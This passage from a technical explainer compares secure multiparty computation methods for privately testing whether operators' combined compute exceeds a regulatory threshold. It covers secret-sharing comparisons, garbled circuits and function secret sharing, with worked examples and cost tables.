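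In the running example, the servers first add 128 to D to keep it from being negative, which gives 126. Suppose r, which can be anything from 0 to 131,071, is 76,877. The servers open c = 77,003. The remainders of c and r after division by 128 are 75 and 77, so the servers face the same comparison as before. The comparison gives a borrow of 1, so the remainder of the hidden number is 75 − 77 + 128 = 126. They subtract this from the hidden number, which leaves 0. If D had not been negative, 128 would have been left. Working modulo a prime, the servers can divide their shares by 128 without sending messages. This gives them shares of 0 or 1, and the threshold bit is 1 minus that value.

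This mask occasionally leaks information. If c were 3, everyone would know that the hidden number was at most 3. With these ranges, c falls close enough to either end to reveal something about the hidden number in about one run in 500. If r has forty more binary digits than the number it hides, the chance is about one in a trillion. Cryptographers call this *statistical* security, which means that what an attacker sees depends on the secrets only with a tiny probability, set in advance by the designer. Under *perfect* security, what an attacker sees doesn't depend on the secrets at all, apart from what the output reveals. The first example, in which r was uniform over all 256 values, is perfectly secure.

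The spare digits let Catrina and de Hoogh's protocol finish in three rounds, or four if most of the servers may be colluding. The answer is again in the last digit of a shared number. Malten and colleagues report that MP-SPDZ, a software framework for secure computation, still used the protocol in 2023. Marquardt's thesis, *MPC Protocols For Comparisons*, describes the Reistad and Catrina–de Hoogh protocols and provides MP-SPDZ implementations of most of the protocols it covers, so a designer who wants to try out the alternatives can start there.

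### Whole-number arithmetic modulo 2^k

Instead of a prime field, the servers can work in a ring (arithmetic modulo 2^k), as in the main example. Here k random binary digits make every possible r equally likely, so the servers never have to discard one. The disadvantage is that division often fails. For example, no whole number times 2 gives 1 modulo 256, but 2 times 129 gives 1 modulo 257.

In either setting, calculating the borrow involves only single bits, so using shares that are 32 digits long is wasteful. *Improved Primitives for MPC over Mixed Arithmetic-Binary Circuits* (Escudero, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020) introduced edaBits to avoid this. An edaBit is a random number that the servers hold both as ordinary shares and as binary digits, with each digit split into one-bit shares that XOR to it. With one-bit shares, XOR needs no messages, and a multiplication requires each server to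 send two bits rather than two 32-digit numbers.

The hard part is giving the servers both XOR shares and ordinary shares of the same random number. Servers can create XOR shares of a random bit without exchanging messages if each picks a bit of its own, but those picks don't work as ordinary shares of that bit. If three servers each pick 1, the XOR is 1 but the sum is 3. The servers need a further protocol, or a dealer, to produce ordinary shares of the same number. According to Wang and colleagues, this offline phase can take several times as much work as the online phase, and sometimes dozens of times as much.

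Rabbit, published by Eleftheria Makri and colleagues in 2021, uses edaBits and needs no spare digits. It works for any number of servers, in a ring or a prime field, whether or not most of the servers are honest. It can also compare S with the threshold directly, without the sign test. The sign test uses only half of the range, which is why a total of 237 passed it by mistake earlier.

Rabbit tests whether S is at least 101 by counting wraps, the times a running total reaches 256 and has 256 subtracted from it. Adding 155 to S causes a wrap exactly when S is at least 101. The servers can't observe that addition directly, but they can add S, r and 155 in two different orders, and the total number of wraps must be the same. For example, if S is 237 and r is 77, both orders wrap once.

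- In the first order, the servers open S + r, which is 314 and wraps to 58. They know that it wrapped because 58 is less than r. Adding 155 then gives 213 with no wrap, so there is one wrap in all.
- In the second order, 155 goes in before r. The final result is again 213. It is not less than r, so adding r caused no wrap.

The one wrap must therefore have come from adding 155 to S, so S is above 100. "58 is less than r" and "213 is less than r" both compare a public number with a hidden one, and the servers can do both comparisons at the same time. The sum itself still mustn't wrap, so the limit M is still needed, but with three operators it could rise from 76 to 85.

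Malten and colleagues estimate that Rabbit's comparison circuit takes about 80 multiplications for 32 digits, against 57 for the tree. They also note that the circuit is correct only with high probability when the modulus isn't a power of two. This is because a fixed number of random binary digits can take a power-of-two number of values, which never matches an odd prime p. If p is 257 and r comes from eight random digits, r can never be 256. A server that saw c = 75 could then rule out a hidden value of 76, since only r = 256 would turn 76 into 75. The mismatch is negligible when p is right next to a large power of two.

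### Two rounds with a dealer

A dealer that makes r alone avoids the mismatch, because it picks r uniformly at random from 0 to p − 1, works out the binary digits itself and shares both. Wang and colleagues argue that earlier systems with dealers underused them by asking only for material that the servers could have made together. A dealer can also hand out complicated combinations of random numbers that the servers could produce only with a great deal of work.

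Their prime-field protocol uses Rabbit's wrap counting but replaces its tree. For each binary place, the servers subtract r's digit from c's, add 1, and add the number of higher places where c and r differ. In the example, where c is 75 and r is 77, the results from the highest place down are 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 3 and 3. A result is zero only at the first place where c and r differ, and only if r has the 1 there, so c is less than r exactly when one of the results is zero. The servers can compute these results without exchanging messages because c is public.

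The servers still have to test hidden numbers for zero, and they do it with a polynomial. With seven places, the numbers are all between 0 and 8, and

f(t) = (1 − t)(2 − t) … (8 − t) / 8!

is 1 when t is 0 and 0 when t is any whole number from 1 to 8. Adding up f over all seven places gives the borrow.

Evaluating f requires powers of a hidden number, up to the eighth. The dealer supplies shares of a random mask and all its needed powers in advance, so the servers avoid repeated multiplications. If the hidden number is 3 and the mask is 10, the servers open 3 − 10 = −7. The square of the hidden number is then 100 + 2 × 10 × (−7) + 49 = 9. As in the earlier multiplication, each server can compute its part of this sum alone, and higher powers work the same way. The servers open the masked numbers for all the places in one round, and opening c takes the only other round. For a 31-digit prime,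 the dealer must supply 992 shared powers for each of the two comparisons in Rabbit's method.

The division by 8! rules out arithmetic modulo 256, because 8! is even. For rings, Wang and colleagues keep a tree but combine more bits at each node. For a group of four random bits, the dealer provides shares of all 15 products, which lets the servers multiply four hidden bits in one round. With groups of up to eight, the tree covers 32 digits in two levels instead of the five a binary tree needs. The dealer's work doubles with each extra bit in the group, and Wang and colleagues' tests ran fastest with a maximum group size between five and eight.

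| Protocol | Arithmetic | Rounds | Security | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damgård and colleagues, 2006 | Prime field | 44 in all, 37 online | Perfect | Honest majority of servers |
| Nishide and Ohta, 2007 | Prime field | 15 in all, 8 online | Perfect | Honest majority of servers |
| Reistad, 2009 | Prime field | 8 in all, 2 online, leaving out openings | Perfect | More than two servers |
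| Catrina and de Hoogh, 2010 | Prime field | 3 online | Statistical | Spare digits, honest majority |
| Rabbit, 2021 | Either | Grows with the logarithm of the digits | Perfect in rings, statistical in prime fields | edaBits |
| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | Prime field | 2 online | Perfect | Dealer that doesn't collude |
| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | Ring | Grows with the logarithm, more slowly | Perfect | Dealer that doesn't collude |

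The round counts are not all comparable. Wang and colleagues list 44 and 15 online rounds, but those figures include the rounds for making random numbers. Reistad puts the online parts at 37 and 8. Reistad's count of two online rounds for the protocol in that paper omits the exchanges in which the servers open masked values, whereas both rounds counted for the 2026 protocol are such exchanges. The fairest baseline for the 2026 protocol is Catrina and de Hoogh's three or four rounds. Every protocol in the table also needs one more message at the end, when the servers send the regulator their shares of the threshold bit.

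"Perfect" in the table describes the protocol on paper. If the servers add checks that stop a malicious server from altering its shares, the result is often only statistically secure, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. For the compute check, a one-in-a-trillion chance of a leak hardly matters. Collusion with the dealer is a much bigger concern, because a single server that learned r could subtract it from c to get the total. Collusion could expose more in the 2026 implementation, where the servers hold every value as a public masked number plus shares of the mask. A dealer that knew the input masks could help one server recover each operator's figure.

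Wang and colleagues recommend the two-round version for small batches of comparisons over slow networks, which fits a compute check because it is a single comparison among distant companies. But using fewer rounds saves only a fraction of a second on a check that runs a few times a year. Unless the parties already have a dealer they all trust, they would do better to generate r themselves beforehand and accept a few more rounds.

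## Comparing with a garbled circuit

A garbled circuit is an encrypted logic circuit that one server, the garbler, prepares and another, the evaluator, runs without learning the values inside. Andrew Yao introduced the technique in the 1980s. It needs no dealer, and the servers exchange the same small number of messages whether the numbers have 8 bits or 32.

### Adding two shares inside a circuit

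Garbling is simplest with two servers, so each operator now splits its figure into two shares instead of three. Suppose A splits 41 into 70 and 227, B splits 36 into 120 and 172, and C splits 25 into 222 and 59. After wrapping, server 1's shares add up to 156 and server 2's to 202. The servers need shares of D = T − S, so server 1 subtracts its sum from 100 and server 2 subtracts its sum from 0. This gives u = 200 and v = 54, which add up to 254, the same D as before.

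The circuit has to find the top digit of u + v. In column addition, each digit of the result is x XOR y XOR c, where x and y are the digits of u and v in that column and c is the carry from the column below. The next carry is 1 if at least two of x, y and c are 1. Kolesnikov, Sadeghi and Schneider (2009), in *How to Combine Homomorphic Encryption and Garbled Circuits*, compute it with a single AND:

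new carry = c XOR ((x XOR c) AND (y XOR c))

If x and y are equal, the formula gives their common value. If they differ, one of the inner brackets is 0, so the carry doesn't change.

In binary, 200 is 11001000 and 54 is 00110110. No column has two 1s, so every carry is 0, and the top digit of the sum is 1 XOR 0 XOR 0 = 1. D is therefore negative and the threshold bit is 1. If the servers had held 127 and 127, which also add up to 254, both of their top digits would be 0. The lowest column would produce a carry that continued through every column to the top, and the top digit of the sum would be 0 XOR 0 XOR 1 = 1.

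Every column except the top one needs one AND gate to produce its carry, so the circuit has k − 1 AND gates, which is 7 for 8 digits and 31 for 32. The rest are XOR gates, which need no garbled tables.

The carry into the top column is 1 exactly when the low parts of u and v, without their top digits, add up to at least 128. This is the same as u's low part being greater than 127 minus v's low part. Here server 1 has 72 and server 2 can compute 73, so there is no carry. Comparing two privately held numbers is Yao's millionaires' problem, so any protocol that solves it and leaves the answer in shares can finish the compute check.

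### Encrypting the circuit

Each wire in the circuit carries a 0 or a 1. For each wire, the garbler draws two random 128-bit strings, called labels, one for 0 and one for 1. The evaluator receives exactly one label per wire. Both labels look random, so it cannot tell which value its label stands for.

To garble an AND gate, the garbler encrypts the correct output label for each of the four input combinations by XORing it with a hash of the two input labels and the gate's number. A hash function turns its input into a random-looking string, so only someone with both input labels can decrypt the output label.

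The evaluator has one label for each input and can decrypt only one of the four rows. Each label has a colour digit. On every wire, one label has colour 0 and the other colour 1, and only the garbler knows which colour goes with which value. The garbler sorts the rows by colour, so the evaluator can find the right row from the colours of its labels.

| Colours of the evaluator's two labels | Values they stand for (known to the garbler) | Label encrypted in this row |
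|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 and 1 | output 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 and 0 | output 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 and 1 | output 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 and 0 | output 0 |

In the 8s column, 200 has the digit 1 and 54 has the digit 0. With no carry, these digits are the gate's inputs, so the evaluator holds labels with colours 1 and 1 and decrypts the last row. This gives it the output label for 0, which it uses at the next gate without knowing that the label stands for 0.

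Kolesnikov and Schneider's *Improved Garbled Circuit* (2008) eliminated the tables for XOR gates. The garbler draws one secret string, Δ, and sets the label for 1 on every wire to that wire's label for 0 XOR Δ. At an XOR gate, the evaluator XORs the two input labels. If both stand for 1, the two Δs cancel, which gives the output label for 0. If only one stands for 1, a single Δ remains, which gives the output label for 1.

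An evaluator with both labels for one wire could XOR them to find Δ, then compute the other label on every wire. A garbled circuit is therefore safe to use only once, and the garbler has to draw new labels for each check.

*Two Halves Make a Whole* (Zahur, Rosulek and Evans, 2015) introduced half-gates, a method that needs only two ciphertexts (encrypted strings the length of a label) for an AND gate and still none for an XOR gate. Each input wire has two labels, one of colour 0 and one of colour 1, and the evaluator holds one label from each wire. To get the output label of an AND gate, the evaluator hashes its two labels separately and XORs the hashes. If its first label has colour 1, it also XORs in the first ciphertext. If its second label has colour 1, it also XORs in the second ciphertext and its own first label.

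The garbler has to make this rule produce the right label in all four rows of the table above.

- For colours 0, 0 the result is H(A0) XOR H(B0), and the garbler makes this the output label for 0.
- For colours 0, 1 the result must be the same label, so the second ciphertext is H(B0) XOR H(B1) XOR A0.
- For colours 1, 0 the result must be the label for 1, so the first ciphertext is H(A0) XOR H(A1) XOR Δ.
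- For colours 1, 1 the garbler has nothing left to choose, but the result is correct anyway. The extra hashes cancel, and A0 XOR A1 cancels the Δ, which leaves H(A0) XOR H(B0).

### Labels for the inputs

The garbler knows u, so it sends the evaluator the label for each of u's digits. It doesn't know v, and if server 2 told it v, it could add u and learn D. If the garbler instead sent both labels for each digit of v, the evaluator would learn Δ.

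The evaluator gets the labels for its own input through oblivious transfer, a protocol in which a sender offers two strings and a receiver gets the one it chooses. The receiver learns nothing about the other string, and the sender does not learn which one the receiver chose. In a simple version for semi-honest servers, the evaluator sends the garbler two public encryption keys but has the private key for only one of them. The garbler encrypts one label under each key. The evaluator can decrypt only the label it wants, and the garbler cannot tell which private key the evaluator has.

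Public-key operations are slow, but the servers can do them in the offline phase by using random strings in place of labels, as Kolesnikov and colleagues describe. The evaluator picks a random digit, say 0, and receives the first of two random masks. The garbler knows both masks. If the evaluator's real digit later turns out to be 1, it sends the garbler 1 XOR 0 = 1, which means "swap". The garbler then hides the label for 1 under the first mask and the label for 0 under the second, and sends both. The evaluator can remove only the first mask, so it gets the label for 1. The garbler sees only a digit that looks random.

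For long inputs, oblivious transfer extension turns a fixed number of public-key transfers, typically 128, into as many transfers as the servers want that take little computation. A 32-digit comparison needs only 32 transfers, so the servers can run them directly.

### An answer that only the regulator can read

The evaluator ends with a single label on the output wire, which stands for the threshold bit. Reading the bit requires decoding information, such as the hashes of the two possible output labels. The garbler sends these hashes to the regulator, and the evaluator sends the regulator its label. The regulator hashes the label and checks which of the two hashes it matches, which reveals the bit to the regulator but to neither server.

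The evaluator could send only the label's colour, a single bit, instead of the full label, but Kolesnikov and colleagues point out that a dishonest evaluator could then flip the answer. It cannot forge the full label for the opposite answer, because it would have to guess 128 random bits. Separate checks are needed to catch a garbler who encrypts the wrong circuit.

### How small the tables have become

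With 32 digits, the carry circuit has 31 AND gates and 92 XOR gates. Each label is 16 bytes. In the four-row version without free XOR gates, every gate takes 64 bytes and the whole circuit takes 7,872 bytes. With half-gates, the circuit takes 992 bytes.

Zahur and colleagues had proved that an AND gate needs at least two ciphertexts in any scheme from a class that covered all the practical techniques then known. Rosulek and Roy got below this bound in 2021 with *Three Halves Make a Whole*. Their evaluator splits each label in half and computes the two halves with different formulas, which depend on random control bits that the garbler encrypts for it. An AND gate then takes 197 bits instead of 256. Cryptographers have since proved that one and a half ciphertexts is the minimum for a broader class of schemes with free XOR.

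| Scheme | Bits per AND gate | Bits per XOR gate | Bytes for the 32-digit circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four rows with colour digits, 1990 | 512 | 512 | 7,872 |
| Free XOR, 2008 | 384 | 0 | 1,488 |
| Half-gates, 2015 | 256 | 0 | 992 |
| Three-halves, 2021 | 197 | 0 | 764 |

The last three schemes in the table depend on an unusual assumption about the hash function, called circular correlation robustness. Every pair of labels differs by the same Δ, so the hashes must look random even when their inputs are related through Δ and they are used to hide Δ. According to *Securely Instantiating ‘Half Gates’ Garbling in the Standard Model*, the only hash functions previously known to satisfy this assumption had proofs in idealised models, which treat a cipher such as AES as a perfectly random shuffle. The paper shows that a weaker property is enough for both half-gates and three-halves, and builds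 hash functions that have this property, with proofs that don't need an idealised model.

A designer can avoid the assumption and still send little data. Rosulek and Roy list a 2015 scheme that assumes only that the cipher behaves like a pseudorandom function, which is the standard assumption about ciphers. It uses two ciphertexts per AND gate and one per XOR gate, or 2,464 bytes for this circuit.

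Newer schemes need only a few bits per gate, but they use different mathematics. *Garbled Circuits with 1 Bit per Gate* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the tables with homomorphic encryption, which lets people compute on encrypted data. The garbler sends an encrypted random seed of 128 digits. Both servers expand it, still encrypted, into one random digit for every gate, and the garbler sends another bit per gate to correct that digit. The scheme's security assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, and that the encryption stays secure when the garbler uses it to encrypt parts of its own secret key.

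*A Unified Framework for Succinct Garbling from Homomorphic Secret Sharing* (Ishai, Li and Lin, 2025) gives a scheme that also averages one bit per gate over a large circuit. The scheme can use lattices or the mathematical groups behind much of today's public-key cryptography, and it again relies on a circular version of the usual assumption.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BitGC Made (More) Efficient*, made XOR gates free again and brought AND gates to 5 bits each. They garbled a circuit for AES, a standard encryption algorithm, in 4 kilobytes. Half-gates would need about 218 kilobytes for an AES circuit with 6,800 AND gates. But garbling took two minutes on one processor core.

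These schemes don't help a circuit as small as the compute check. Liu and colleagues' scheme sends one bit for each of the circuit's 123 gates, plus 128 encrypted seed digits regardless of circuit size. The encrypted digits are much longer than labels, but even at the length of a label they would take 2,048 bytes, twice as much as the entire half-gates circuit.

*Breaking the $\Omega(|C|\kappa)$ Barrier on Garbled Circuit Size* (Li and Song, 2026) gives the first scheme that avoids lattices, treats the hash as an ideal random function, and has a size per gate that does not grow with the required level of statistical security. The scheme also adds data that grows with the circuit's depth, which is the length of the longest chain of gates where each needs the output of the one before. All 31 AND gates in the carry circuit form one chain, so the added data outweighs the saving.

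For a check that runs a few times a year, half-gates is small enough. Switching to three-halves would save 228 bytes.

### Why the rounds don't grow

With secret shares, each multiplication in a chain requires a round of communication. A garbled circuit avoids this because the garbler chooses both labels for every input wire, so it can work out the labels on all the other wires and prepare every table before anyone enters a number. It sends all the tables at once, and the evaluator then works through the chain without further messages from the garbler.

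This also allows a smaller circuit than the tree of 57 multiplications, since the chain of 31 AND gates costs no extra rounds.

After the offline work, the evaluator sends its masked digits and the garbler replies with the labels. *Efficient 2PC for Constant Round Secure Equality Testing and Comparison* (Lu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) counts this exchange as two rounds. One more message carries the output label to the regulator.

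| What the servers send (k = 32, half-gates) | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Public-key work for 32 oblivious transfers | about 3,072 |
| Tables for 31 AND gates | 992 |
| Labels for the garbler's 32 digits | 512 |
| The evaluator's 32 masked digits | 4 |
| Two masked labels for each of these digits | 1,024 |
| Two hashes and the output label, to the regulator | 48 |
| Total | about 5,650 |

The first row uses one of two transfer protocols from Kolesnikov and colleagues. The other sends twice as much data but doesn't rely on an idealised hash. Lu and colleagues report a third less online traffic for garbled comparisons than this table does, probably because labels that always differ by Δ let the garbler send one masked string per transfer instead of two.

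The total data sent is smaller than a short email with a logo in it. The computation is also small, since with half-gates the garbler makes four hash calls per AND gate and the evaluator makes two, or 124 and 62 in total.

The garbler could send the tables offline, but they are so small that it might as well send them with the labels. Sending them together also avoids a gap in the security argument, because the usual definition of a secure garbling scheme fixes the inputs before the evaluator sees the circuit and does not automatically cover an evaluator that chooses its input afterwards.

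### More than two parties

In the two-server design, the circuit has 31 AND gates however many operators take part, because the servers add up the shares before garbling. Each operator sends only two numbers but must trust the two servers not to collude. If operators A and B ran the servers, C's secret would depend on two competitors not colluding. The regulator could act as the evaluator, since it will learn the bit anyway, but then a garbler who colluded with the regulator could reveal every operator's figure.

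Alternatively, all the operators can garble the circuit together, as Donald Beaver, Silvio Micali and Phillip Rogaway showed in 1990. The operators use an ordinary secure computation protocol to produce the garbled circuit, so that none of them knows what the labels stand for. The number of rounds in that protocol grows with the depth of the computation, but each gate's table depends only on the labels and masks of its own wires. The operators can therefore produce all the tables in parallel, and the number of rounds is the same for any circuit.

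For a long time the approach was too inefficient to use against malicious parties. Wang, Ranellucci and Katz built the first working version in *Global-Scale Secure Multiparty Computation* (2017), using authenticated garbling. The parties hold the tables as shares, with tags that let the others detect any change. All but one send their shares to the remaining party, which evaluates the circuit and stops if someone has altered a share. The protocol stays secure even if every party except one is malicious.

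So operator C no longer has to trust any server. Even if A, B and the regulator worked together and broke the rules, they would learn only what they could infer about C's figure from the threshold bit. But every operator has to run a server and stay online.

The circuit also gets bigger because it now has to add the operators' inputs. Each operator can enter its own number as a share of D. A enters 100 − 41 = 59, B enters −36, which wraps to 220, and C enters −25, which wraps to 231. The three add up to 254 after wrapping. This addition needed no AND gates with secret shares, but inside the circuit it takes 31 for each operator after the first, which comes to 62 for three operators and 589 for twenty.

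Wang, Ranellucci and Katz report that each party's traffic is about 2.28 kilobits per AND gate, multiplied by the number of other parties. That is roughly 35 kilobytes per operator with three operators and 3.2 megabytes with twenty. Small circuits need somewhat more traffic per gate, because the protocol filters out faulty random material by combining it in groups, and the groups have to be larger when there are few of them. Each party also does a one-time setup, which used 57 kilobytes of traffic with three parties.

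*Global-Scale Secure Multiparty Computation* reports running times for AES, which has over a hundred times as many AND gates as the three-operator check. Three parties in the same Amazon cloud region took 95 milliseconds. Fourteen parties, each in a different city, across five continents took 20 seconds, including a quarter of a second for the online phase. With 128 parties around the world, it took under three minutes. For very large groups, *Scalable Multiparty Garbling*, by Beck, Goel and colleagues, gives a protocol in which each party's traffic falls as more parties join.

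The operators can also combine the two approaches. Twenty operators could secret-share their figures among three servers and have the servers run the multiparty protocol, which brings the circuit back down to 62 gates. The figures then stay secret as long as at least one of the three servers is honest, and most of the operators don't have to run the protocol.

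## Comparing with function secret sharing

A garbled circuit needs two messages between the servers before the regulator can get its answer. Function secret sharing (FSS) needs only one exchange, in which each server sends a single masked number. It does this by reintroducing the dealer, who prepares the comparison in advance and gives each server a key.

### A list of answers, split in two

The servers hold the same shares as in the garbled circuit, 200 and 54, which add up to D = 254. In the offline phase, the dealer picks the mask r = 77 and gives the servers random shares of it, say 30 and 47. The dealer also writes a list with one entry for each possible value of the masked number c, from 0 to 255. Entry c is the top digit of c − 77. The dealer doesn't know D or c, but it needs only r to fill in the list. The entries from 77 to 204 are 0 and the rest are 1.

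The dealer then splits each entry into two random bits that XOR to it and gives each server one list of bits. The online phase has three steps.

1. Each server adds its share of r to its share of D and sends the result to the other. They send 230 and 101, which add up to c = 75 after wrapping.
2. Each server looks up entry 75 in its own list.
3. Each server sends that bit to the regulator, who XORs the two. Entry 75 was 1, so the threshold bit is 1.

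Each list takes only 32 bytes. With 32-bit numbers, each list would have more than four billion entries and take up over 500 megabytes, and every check needs a new list. Function secret sharing (FSS) replaces the lists with short keys.

FSS splits a secret function f into two keys. Each server combines its key with a public input x to get an output share, without help from the other server. The two shares add up to f(x) for every x, and one key alone reveals nothing about f except the range of its inputs and outputs. Here f is the function that the dealer's list describes, and x is c.

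Short keys can't be perfectly secure. According to a 2021 survey, *Function Secret Sharing and Homomorphic Secret Sharing*, the best perfectly secure scheme is to split the whole list of f's values, even when f is zero everywhere except at one secret point. Short keys therefore depend on an assumption about what attackers can compute, usually that a pseudorandom generator is secure. Such a generator stretches a short random string into a long random-looking one, and designers can build it from the AES cipher.

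The check can use a distributed comparison function (DCF), which is FSS for a function that outputs a set value when x is below a secret point and 0 otherwise. Here the set value is 1 and the secret point is 77.

### Walking down the tree

*Function Secret Sharing for Mixed-Mode and Fixed-Point Secure Computation* (Boyle, Chandran and colleagues, 2021) gave a DCF whose keys are about a quarter of the previous size. Each key contains a random 128-bit seed and a list of correction words, one for each bit of the input plus a final one. The two keys have different seeds but the same correction words.

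Each server walks down a binary tree with 256 leaves, one for each possible c. It starts at the root with its seed and goes left when the next digit of c is 0 and right when it is 1, until it reaches the leaf for c. At every step it feeds its current seed into the generator, which outputs a new seed, a value and a control bit for each of the two branches. The server keeps the outputs for the branch it takes and adds the value to a running total, which is a single bit here. If its control bit from the previous step was 1, it also applies the correction word for the current level. Server 1's control bit starts at 0 and server 2's starts at 1.

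The dealer knows both seeds, so it can compute what each server will compute along the path to leaf 77. It chooses the correction words to keep the following two conditions true.

- On the path to 77, the servers have unrelated seeds and opposite control bits.
- Off that path, they have the same seed and the same control bit.

The step for the 4s place shows how a correction word does this, here with seeds shortened to four bits. The secret point has a 1 in this place, so the right branch stays on the path and the left branch leaves it. If the generator gives server 1 the left seed 1011 and server 2 the left seed 0110, the dealer puts their XOR, 1101, into the correction word. Only the server with control bit 1, say server 2, applies the correction. Its left seed becomes 0110 XOR 1101 = 1011, the same as server 1's. The correction also changes server 2's right seed, say from 1000 to 0101,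 but this still differs from server 1's right seed of 0011. Another part of the correction word adjusts the control bits in the same way.

Once the servers have the same seed, they get the same generator output at every later step. Their control bits also match, so both apply a correction or neither does. From then on they add equal values, which cancel when the regulator XORs the two totals.

The answer therefore depends only on where c leaves the path. The dealer sets the value part of each correction word so that the two totals XOR to 1 if c leaves to the left, meaning c is below 77, and to 0 if it leaves to the right. If c never leaves the path, it equals 77, so the last correction word makes the result 0.

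| Place | 128 | 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit of the secret point, 77 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Digit of c = 75 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The two servers' seeds | differ | differ | differ | differ | differ | same | same | same |
| XOR of the two running totals | random | random | random | random | random | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A server can't see any of this from its own key, because its seeds look random at every node, whether or not the other server has the same ones. The correction words look random too, because each one mixes in a seed that only the other server can compute. If the two servers compared seeds, they would find the path and therefore r.

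### One key for the top digit

The entries in the dealer's list are 1 up to 76, 0 from 77 to 204, and 1 again from 205, so the list's value at c depends on both whether c is below 77 and whether c is below 205. A 2019 construction by Boyle, Gilboa and Ishai used one DCF key for each of these two comparisons.

The protocol in Boyle and colleagues' 2021 paper needs only one key if the interval being tested is public. The interval is public in the compute check, since the servers test whether D lies between 128 and 255. The mask shifts both ends of the interval by the same secret amount, so the two secret points are always 128 apart. The servers can therefore shift c by 128 and compare it with the first point again, using the same key, instead of comparing c with the second point.

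For the top digit, this gives a simple rule. The threshold bit is the XOR of three bits:

- whether c is below r,
- whether c + 128, after wrapping, is below r,
- the top digit of c.

With c = 75 and r = 77, the first comparison gives 1 because 75 is below 77. The shifted number is 203, so the second comparison gives 0. The top bit of 75 is 0, and the XOR of the three values is 1. If r had been 200, c would be 198 and the shifted number 70. Both are below 200, so both comparisons give 1. The top bit of 198 is also 1, so the XOR is again 1. Other intervals also need a correction that depends on r, which the dealer computes and distributes in shares.

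A DCF can also shorten the computation of the top digit. In the bit-decomposition method, most of the work went into computing the borrow, which is 1 if the low part of c is below the low part of r. One DCF key for the low seven digits replaces the whole tree of multiplications and gives shares of the borrow in a single evaluation. The dealer supplies shares of r's top digit for the final XOR.

The interval method is more useful when the servers want to avoid the sign test. They can mask S instead of D and check whether S lies between 101 and 255. A total of 237, which wrongly passed the sign test, then correctly gives 1. One key can also work for several public thresholds. For n-bit inputs, the dealer adds only one n-bit number to each server's key for each extra interval. A regulator could test 10^25 and 10^26 with one masked sum, though two answers reveal more about the total than one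 does.

### What it costs

In the online phase of function secret sharing, each server sends n bits in one round, or four bytes when n = 32. Boyle and colleagues note that no one-round protocol can send less. In the usual garbled-circuit protocol, one server sends 256n bits, or 1,024 bytes for the same n, and the servers need two rounds. In both methods, the servers send one more message to the regulator.

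The computation is also small. A server calls the generator once per binary digit, so an evaluation at n = 32 takes 32 calls.

The overhead is in the two keys, which take about 2n(λ + n) bits in total for a seed length of λ bits and outputs of n bits. At n = 32 and λ = 128, that is 10,240 bits (1,280 bytes). The earlier DCF would have needed about 2n(4λ + n), or 34,816 bits. The compute check needs only a one-bit output, for which Boyle and colleagues' exact formula gives 8,642 bits for the two keys.

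| Number of binary digits, n | Whole list, per server | Two DCF keys, one-bit output |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 bytes | 294 bytes |
| 16 | 8 kilobytes | 556 bytes |
| 32 | 537 megabytes | 1,080 bytes |

For the compute check, the keys save little space over a garbled circuit. Boyle and colleagues report that their keys for an interval test on 16-bit numbers take 4,992 bits, against 15,616 for a garbled circuit. But their test returns its result as shares of a 16-bit number, which makes the circuit larger. The carry circuit for the 32-bit check takes 992 bytes with half-gates, about the same as the keys.

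### One key for each check

A key works for only one value of r, and, as in the bit-decomposition method, each mask is safe for only one opening.

If the servers reused a key, the regulator's answers would also gradually reveal r. Each answer from a DCF key shows whether a known number is below r, so eight well-chosen numbers would be enough to find an 8-bit r, and 32 to find a 32-bit one. Anyone who also had c could then subtract r to get the total.

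Keys for a thousand checks take up little more than a megabyte, so nobody needs to reuse one. The dealer could deliver several years' worth at once, delete the masks and take no further part.

### What the dealer could learn

The dealer knows r, so it could work out the total if it saw c. The servers therefore need to exchange their masked shares over an encrypted connection, and the dealer can't be one of the servers.

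Encryption doesn't help if a server colludes with the dealer. In the compute check, the two together would learn the total but not the separate figures, because the servers add up the operators' shares before they mask anything. They would learn much more in another version of the protocol that Boyle and colleagues describe, where the dealer gives each operator its own mask and the operators publish masked inputs.

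For example, A, B and C might get the masks 50, 60 and 69. They send 91, 96 and 94 to both servers, which add up to 25 after wrapping. Each server computes c = 100 − 25 = 75 and evaluates its key without having to contact the other. But a server that got the masks from the dealer could recover their inputs, 41, 36 and 25.

In the garbled-circuit design with two servers, the operators rely on one pair of companies not colluding. With function secret sharing, they rely on three pairs, because the dealer must also not collude with either server. A dealer could also hand out corrupt keys that make the answer wrong.

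### Making the keys without a dealer

The two servers can generate the keys themselves with a secure two-party protocol. This is difficult because choosing a correction word requires knowing which node is on the path to r, and neither server is allowed to know that.

*Distributed Function Secret Sharing and Applications* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds on a technique from Floram, a 2017 system. The servers start with shares of the binary digits of r, which determine a path through the tree. At each level, each server expands every node of its tree, then XORs all the left seeds together and, separately, all the right seeds. The servers have identical seeds from nodes off the path, so these cancel when the two servers' left sums are XORed, and likewise for the right sums. One side leaves the XOR of the two seeds that stay on the path, and the other leaves the XOR of the two that leave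 it. A small secure selection, controlled by the shared digit of r, picks the second of these, and the servers open it as the seed part of the correction word.

The value part also depends on which server has control bit 1 on the path. To determine this, each server counts the 1s among its control bits across the whole level. The two servers' bits match off the path, so their counts differ by exactly one, and the server with the larger count has the 1 on the path. Because the counts differ by one, comparing them takes a single secure AND on the last two binary digits of each.

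Xing and colleagues tested key generation for a full comparison on two simulated networks. A full comparison uses two DCF keys in their design. The slower network had a 20-millisecond delay and 40 megabits per second of bandwidth.

| Digits | Fast local network | Slow network | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.16 s | 4.8 s | 0.28 MB |
| 16 | 0.35 s | 9.3 s | 0.55 MB |
| 18 | 0.54 s | 10.6 s | 0.61 MB |

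With the keys in place, a 16-digit comparison on the slow network took about 10 milliseconds, and each server sent two bytes.

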